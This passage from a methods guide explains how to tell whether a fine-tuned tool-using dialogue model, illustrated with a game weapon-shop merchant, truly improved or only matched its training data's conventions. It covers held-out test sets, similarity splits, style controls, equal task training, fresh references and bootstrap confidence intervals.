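Rewarding a model for the result of a task, instead of for imitation, can also help a gain carry over, as in Kim and colleagues' study of Korean data services. But MTTOD was trained with a similar reward and its replies got worse, so the reward also has to cover other things users care about, such as understanding the answer.

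## How to separate better behaviour from a closer match to the data

Human ratings or completed tasks can show that a gain was smaller than it looked, but not why the scores rose. To find out, a developer can change something players would never notice, such as who wrote the reference answers, and measure the gain again. Any gain from better behaviour should mostly remain, while any gain from matching the data's conventions should shrink.

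### The gain on new data

The most direct comparison needs a second test set with different writers, tools and setting, such as a repair shop at a spaceport. The original and fine-tuned models are both run on the two test sets with the same prompts and scoring program. The scores below are invented.

| Test data | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same writers, tools and setting as the training data | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
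| New writers, tools and setting | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Of the 0.14 gained on the familiar data, 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09 did not carry over.

This 0.09 may include real improvement. The model may have learned how the weapon shop's search tool handles vague descriptions, which helps every player in that game but nobody at the spaceport. The new test may also be harder, so the same improvement raises the score less. The new references also have their own conventions. If their writers like long replies, a model that has learned to be brief scores lower, even though players may not mind short replies. The remaining 0.05 is not certain to be better behaviour, because both groups of writers may share habits that the original model lacks.

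A third test that changes only the writers makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose the gain falls from 0.14 to 0.10 when new people write the conversations but the tools, stock and setting stay the same, and then to 0.05 when the tools and setting change too. A studio that will use the model only in this shop should care most about the 0.10 gain, since its players will be new writers using the same tools. A studio that wants to reuse the model in other games should look at the 0.05 gain.

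A public benchmark does not count as new data if the training set borrows from it. *GenesisFunc* (2026) treats the Berkeley function-calling leaderboard as familiar because its training tools come from that leaderboard, and uses two other benchmarks as new data. Test data can also resemble training data even if it is more recent than the model. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), on forecasting models, used only test data from after every model's release and still found signs of familiarity from training. *Toolcompass* (2026) has a stricter design for tools. Each new task needs at least one tool that was absent from training, and the model sees that tool's description only during the test.

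The new test must also be one where having the skill could raise the score. Spiesberger and colleagues used science questions to check whether training on logic puzzles carried over, and they acknowledge that this was an imperfect control. A lack of improvement on such a test would be weak evidence that the model had not become better at logic.

In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a stronger model's successful solutions to tasks from ToolBench, a public set of tool-use tasks. They tested the models on StableToolBench, which comes from the same source, and on TMDB and ToolHop, which have different tools. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

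| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before and after | Gain | Qwen3-8B before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench (familiar) | 43.4 to 53.8 | 10.4 | 47.6 to 59.1 | 11.4 |
| TMDB (new) | 69.0 to 65.0 | −4.0 | 79.0 to 70.0 | −9.0 |
| ToolHop (new) | 16.7 to 27.4 | 10.8 | 38.6 to 43.7 | 5.1 |

Qwen2.5-7B's whole gain appeared to carry over to ToolHop and none of it to TMDB, so the conclusion would have depended on which test was used if there had been only one. ToolHop requires several steps of reasoning, while TMDB depends on choosing the right function and arguments, so the training may have improved planning and harmed precision. The loss of four tasks on TMDB could also be chance, since all the TMDB scores are whole numbers, which suggests a test of about 100 tasks. Gao and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to try out tools before using them, and then rewarded it for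 correct answers. This version gained 22.9, 17.0 and 20.7 points on the three tests, so a large gain on familiar data can carry over.

Published gains on new data are often the largest observed. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tool-calling precision by 47.9% on the dataset's own test set. On external benchmarks, the largest gain in this measure among the tuned Qwen models was 18.1%. The gap is wide, but subtracting one figure from the other is valid only if both came from the same model.

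### Gains by similarity to the training data

A developer without a second dataset can divide the existing test set. For each test dialogue, a program finds the most similar training dialogue, by shared words, embeddings or goals. The developer then groups the test dialogues by this similarity, choosing the boundaries before looking at any scores, and plots the gain for each group. The invented scores below have the same averages as before, 0.48 and 0.62.

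| Similarity to the nearest training dialogue | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Low | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

Plots should show the gain over the original model, not just the tuned model's score, because dialogues that resemble the training data may be common, simple requests that the original model also handles better.

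An average score can hide poor results on unfamiliar items if the test set contains few of them. *Rethinking the generalization of drug target affinity prediction algorithms* (2025) studied models that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. For one protein, a random split left 88% of the test items highly similar to the training data. When the test set contained roughly equal numbers of items from each of three similarity ranges, the models performed worse on items that were less similar to the training data.

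*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* divides test questions from Natural Questions, a set of search-engine questions, by whether the training data contained a paraphrase of the question, only its answer, or neither. The table gives each model's percentage of exactly correct answers. Fusion-in-Decoder looks up passages in Wikipedia, while BART answers from memory.

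| Method | All questions | Question in training | Only answer in training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART's overall score of 26.5% came almost entirely from questions or answers it had seen. The fall across the columns may also be partly because the unseen answers include fewer common ones, such as countries, and rare answers are harder.

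To test whether similarity causes the gain, a developer can remove the training items closest to the test items and retrain. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) did this for CLIP, a model that links images with text. Removing training images close to the test images lowered accuracy far more than removing images at random. The comparison with random removal is essential with small datasets, because if a studio drops ten of its 40 training conversations, the score may fall simply because the model has less training data.

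Even if the gain is the same at every level of similarity to the training data, it could still come from matching the dataset's conventions. If the same people wrote every dialogue, their habits also appear in the low-similarity group. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on exact copies of half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on that half and by 6.5 points on the other half, which the model had not seen. Splitting test data by similarity therefore detects recall better than it detects shared style.

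### Style controls and copied answers

A more direct way to estimate the effect of style is to prompt the original model to write in the references' style, without training it. The developer gives both models a prompt that describes only the references' habits, such as short sentences, the word "traveller" and comparison operators written out in words. The prompt should not explain when to use a tool or which facts to mention. Suppose it raises the original model's score from 0.48 to 0.53 and leaves the tuned model's at 0.62. The gap then shrinks from 0.14 to 0.09, so the prompt reproduces 0.05 of the gain from training.

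This 0.05 may include better behaviour, since some players prefer short replies. The prompt may also miss habits the developer has not noticed, so part of the remaining 0.09 may still be style. In the 2025 competition, prompts alone raised two teams' scores on the tool-using task by 0.09 and 0.16, but those prompts also changed how the model used its tools.

Fine-tuning can capture habits of style that are hard to describe. To measure how much they contribute to the score, the developer can train a separate adapter on replies by the same writers about subjects that never occur in the test, such as a baker's gossip. For function calls, the equivalent is training on unrelated tools whose arguments follow the same conventions. Without new replies, the developer can shuffle the existing ones so that each follows the wrong question. The model can then learn their length, tone and stock phrases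 but not which reply suits which question. It also learns to ignore the player, so this version may understate how much style contributes to the score.

The simplest control is a program, with no language model, that finds the training turn most similar to the player's question and copies its function call and reply. If a player asks about the Short Sword, it might return the call for the Long Sword and the Long Sword's price. If copying scores nearly as high as the tuned model, the test cannot distinguish a useful shopkeeper from a program that repeats old answers. On Natural Questions, copying did as well as the fine-tuned BART. A low score for copying is less informative, since a model can reuse phrases and argument formats without copying whole turns.

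### The same task training for every model

The original model may score badly because it hasn't been trained on the test's kind of task. Equal task training addresses this by training both models on the same additional data before the test. That data should be in the same format but come from a separate source, such as conversations by other writers with other tools, because training the original model on the shopkeeper training set would recreate the tuned model. If the tuned model's lead nearly disappears, the original mostly lacked training on the task. If the lead remains, the tuned model learned something more from the shopkeeper data, which could be a skill or the makers' own conventions.

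Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, used this method to compare 56 base models, which are models without chat training. They divided them into older and newer models at November 2023, around the time when developers began to report including task-like data in pretraining. Larger training budgets also raise scores, so the researchers fitted the formula

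accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the level at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

All the models then trained on the same data. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, a set of maths problems, it was about 600,000 maths examples. To check the method, the team also fine-tuned copies of the older models to create an artificial lead, then gave the copies and the originals the same further training. The table shows the leads in percentage points.

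| Comparison | MMLU: before | MMLU: after | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without fine-tuning | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

None of the leads after equal training was statistically significant. Another experiment suggests that memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' leads. On ARC, a set of school-level questions, newer models had no lead when the program chose the answer to which each model assigned the highest probability. They led by 12 points when the same questions were in multiple-choice form. After all the models had been trained on multiple-choice questions, that lead fell to 1.4 points.

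Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training data, then measured how similar the model rankings were across benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A ranking after equal training therefore better predicts how the models will compare on another task once a developer has trained them for it.

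There are several objections to reading these results as proof that fine-tuning gains are empty. Practice can teach real skills, and 600,000 maths examples are much more than an introduction to a format. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks with anomalies in fine-tuning, such as no improvement for more than a fifth of the models, which may have made the method look more reliable than it is. Nearly all the remaining benchmarks have fixed answers, unlike conversation with a shopkeeper. They also distinguish a model's potential after training from its readiness for use. Players interact with the model that the studio releases, so they still benefit from a gain that reflects better behaviour, even if the original model could have matched it with practice.

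The result also depends on the practice data. Wang and Heckel trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four maths datasets, and its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 percentage points. Their reinforcement learning method was more stable and used 6.6 times as much computation as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for supervised training. Before practice, one base model solved 0.6% of a set of maths problems and a fine-tuned version solved 50.0%, but the gap shrank to 5.8 points after both had practised.

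The method relies on the model's most frequent answer, so it would not suit shopkeeper dialogue, where good replies to the same question rarely match word for word. It also failed badly on a medical diagnosis test, where a model that skipped the initial practice with one correct answer ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

Equal training on a test's format does not always close a gap in scores. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without certain biology texts scored poorly on a multiple-choice test of that material. To check whether the format was the problem, the researchers trained these models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents. They concluded that the models lacked the knowledge.

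### New names and new wording for the same action

Renaming a tool can show whether a model understands the tool's description or has only learned its name. For instance, the developer changes check_price to lookup_cost in the tool list, the reference calls and the program that runs them. A separate version of the test keeps the tool names but rewords the requests, so "What does the Short Sword cost?" becomes "How much do you want for the Short Sword?" The correct action stays the same, so a model that understands the request and the tool list should do equally well on each version. Both the original and the fine-tuned model have to take all of them.

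It is best to change names and wording separately, because the published experiments found that a fine-tuned model can handle one change well and the other badly. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) likewise separates new prompt formats from new tools and situations. It reports that supervised fine-tuning on its own often raises scores on familiar data while making the model dependent on the training format.

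A person should check that each reworded request still has the same correct call, and the scoring program should accept equivalent argument values. A gain that remains on the reworded test can still come partly from matching the dataset's conventions, because renaming a tool does not change the dataset makers' habits about when to call it or whether to split a search into two calls.

### Fresh references and independent judgements

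Rescoring is one of the easiest tests to run, because it needs no new output from either model. People who have not seen the training data or its guidelines write new reference answers to the same test questions, and the developer scores the saved outputs against them. Suppose the gain was 0.14 with the old references and is 0.10 with the new ones. The outputs did not change, so 0.04 of the gain depended on the old references. Some of that 0.04 may still reflect useful content if the new writers left out facts that players need.

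To reduce the penalty for a good but unexpected reply, the program should also compare each reply with several references per turn and keep the highest score, not the average. For function calls, the developer can list all the calls that would work, or run the calls and compare the results.

A second metric helps only if the developer did not use it to train the model, choose a prompt or select the best checkpoint. It should also have different weaknesses from the first. Durmus and colleagues recommend comparing metrics with simple properties such as length. On one set of conversations, the dialogue metric USL-H correlated slightly more with reply length (0.506) than with human ratings (0.496). If fine-tuning on detailed replies makes a model's answers longer, its score on such a metric may rise for that reason alone. It therefore helps to report the average reply length before and after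 tuning alongside the scores.

Human judges can compare the two models directly. They see the conversation, the tool's result and both replies, with the replies in random order and the models' names hidden. They should judge separately which reply is more accurate and which they would rather receive, so that an appealing style doesn't distract them from an error such as a wrong price. The judges should not have written the training data, and they should be allowed to declare a tie. If the tuned model wins 60 of 100 comparisons, each from a different conversation and with no ties, the 95% interval for its true win rate is about 50% to 70%, which is only moderate evidence of an improvement.

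Judging replies one at a time does not show how an error affects the rest of a conversation. Nekvinda and Dušek reviewed 13 systems tested on MultiWOZ. Seven had only the three standard automatic scores, four had human ratings of single outputs, and two had human evaluation of full dialogues. A studio can have people play through whole visits to the shop, then use a program to compare the price the merchant gave with the price in the database, check that the player owns the weapon they asked for, and flag any sale they did not request. These checks cannot measure charm or patience, but a model cannot raise its score on them by copying the reference writers' conventions.

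### Resampling whole dialogues

A measured gain depends partly on which dialogues happen to be in the test. A bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing test set, estimates how much. With 40 dialogues, it works as follows:

1. For each dialogue, subtract the original model's score from the tuned model's score.
2. Draw 40 dialogues at random, returning each one before the next draw, so that some occur several times and others not at all.
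3. Average the differences in this sample.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and sort the averages. The middle 95% of them form a 95% confidence interval for the gain.

Some scores, such as an F1 score over all calls, are not simple averages over dialogues. The program has to recalculate these scores for both models in each sample.

The draw has to take whole dialogues because turns in the same dialogue are not independent. If the merchant misunderstands which sword the player wants, several turns in a row may go wrong. With m turns per dialogue and a correlation of ρ between the gains on any two of them, the turns are worth only

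total turns ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If 40 dialogues have seven turns each and ρ is 0.3, the 280 turns are worth 280 ÷ 2.8 = 100. Resampling single turns would make the interval much too narrow.

The same problem arises when several outputs come from one prompt. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) notes that its 40 rated outputs per model version come from eight task templates and are not 40 independent tasks, but calculates its intervals as if the outputs were independent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allowed for a similar problem among models by treating each model family as a group.

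If the gains across n dialogues have a standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval is roughly the average gain ± 1.96 × s ÷ √n. In the invented example, if each test has 40 dialogues and s is 0.30, the margin is 1.96 × 0.30 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.09.

| Quantity | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on familiar data | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Gain on new data | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
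| Part that did not carry over | 0.09 | −0.04 to 0.22 |

The model almost certainly improved on the familiar test, but the developer cannot tell whether any of the gain failed to carry over. The last interval is the widest because it combines the uncertainty of two tests. Each test would need about 90 dialogues before the interval around an estimate of 0.09 excluded zero. Measuring a single gain to within 0.03 would take about 385 dialogues. Splitting 40 dialogues into three similarity groups increases the margin to about 0.16 for a group of 13.

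More dialogues from the same writers would narrow the interval, but the model could still score higher by matching those writers' conventions. The interval also leaves out the variation in scores between training runs with different random seeds, so the developer should repeat the fine-tuning a few times and report the spread.

### What to report

Even a careful experiment is hard to interpret if the report doesn't explain how the scoring worked. Nekvinda and Dušek found that the 13 MultiWOZ systems had used five different methods to replace names and other details with placeholders before scoring. Among responses with placeholders, only 17.5% were identical in all the versions, so teams had calculated BLEU against different references for the same conversations. Nekvinda and Dušek recommend using standard metric code, processing text consistently, and publishing the exact scoring scripts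 and the systems' outputs.

Reports should also describe the search for overlap between training and test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for identical passages, near copies and similar meaning. If no such check exists, it is better to say so. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* states that there is no record of a check for items shared between its 1,063 training prompts and its test prompts.

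The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

| What to state | Example for the weapon shop |
|---|---|
| The exact comparison | Same model, prompts and tools before and after training |
| Each score separately | Function calls 0.40 to 0.64, BLEURT 0.56 to 0.60, average 0.48 to 0.62 |
| Overlap between training and test data | Same four writers and same tools, with no copied dialogues found by word overlap or embeddings |
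| Gain on new data | 0.10 with new writers, 0.05 with new writers, tools and setting |
| Controls | Original model with a style prompt: 0.53 |
| Uncertainty | 40 dialogues, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.23, three training runs |
| Selection | Best of 12 versions, chosen on separate development data |
| Effect on users | Correct price given in 71 of 100 played conversations before training and 83 of 100 after |
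| Materials | Metric versions, scoring scripts and all outputs |

If a small team can't run every test, it makes sense to start with new references for the existing outputs and a hundred blind comparisons, because neither requires more training or rewards the tuned model for matching the original writers' habits.
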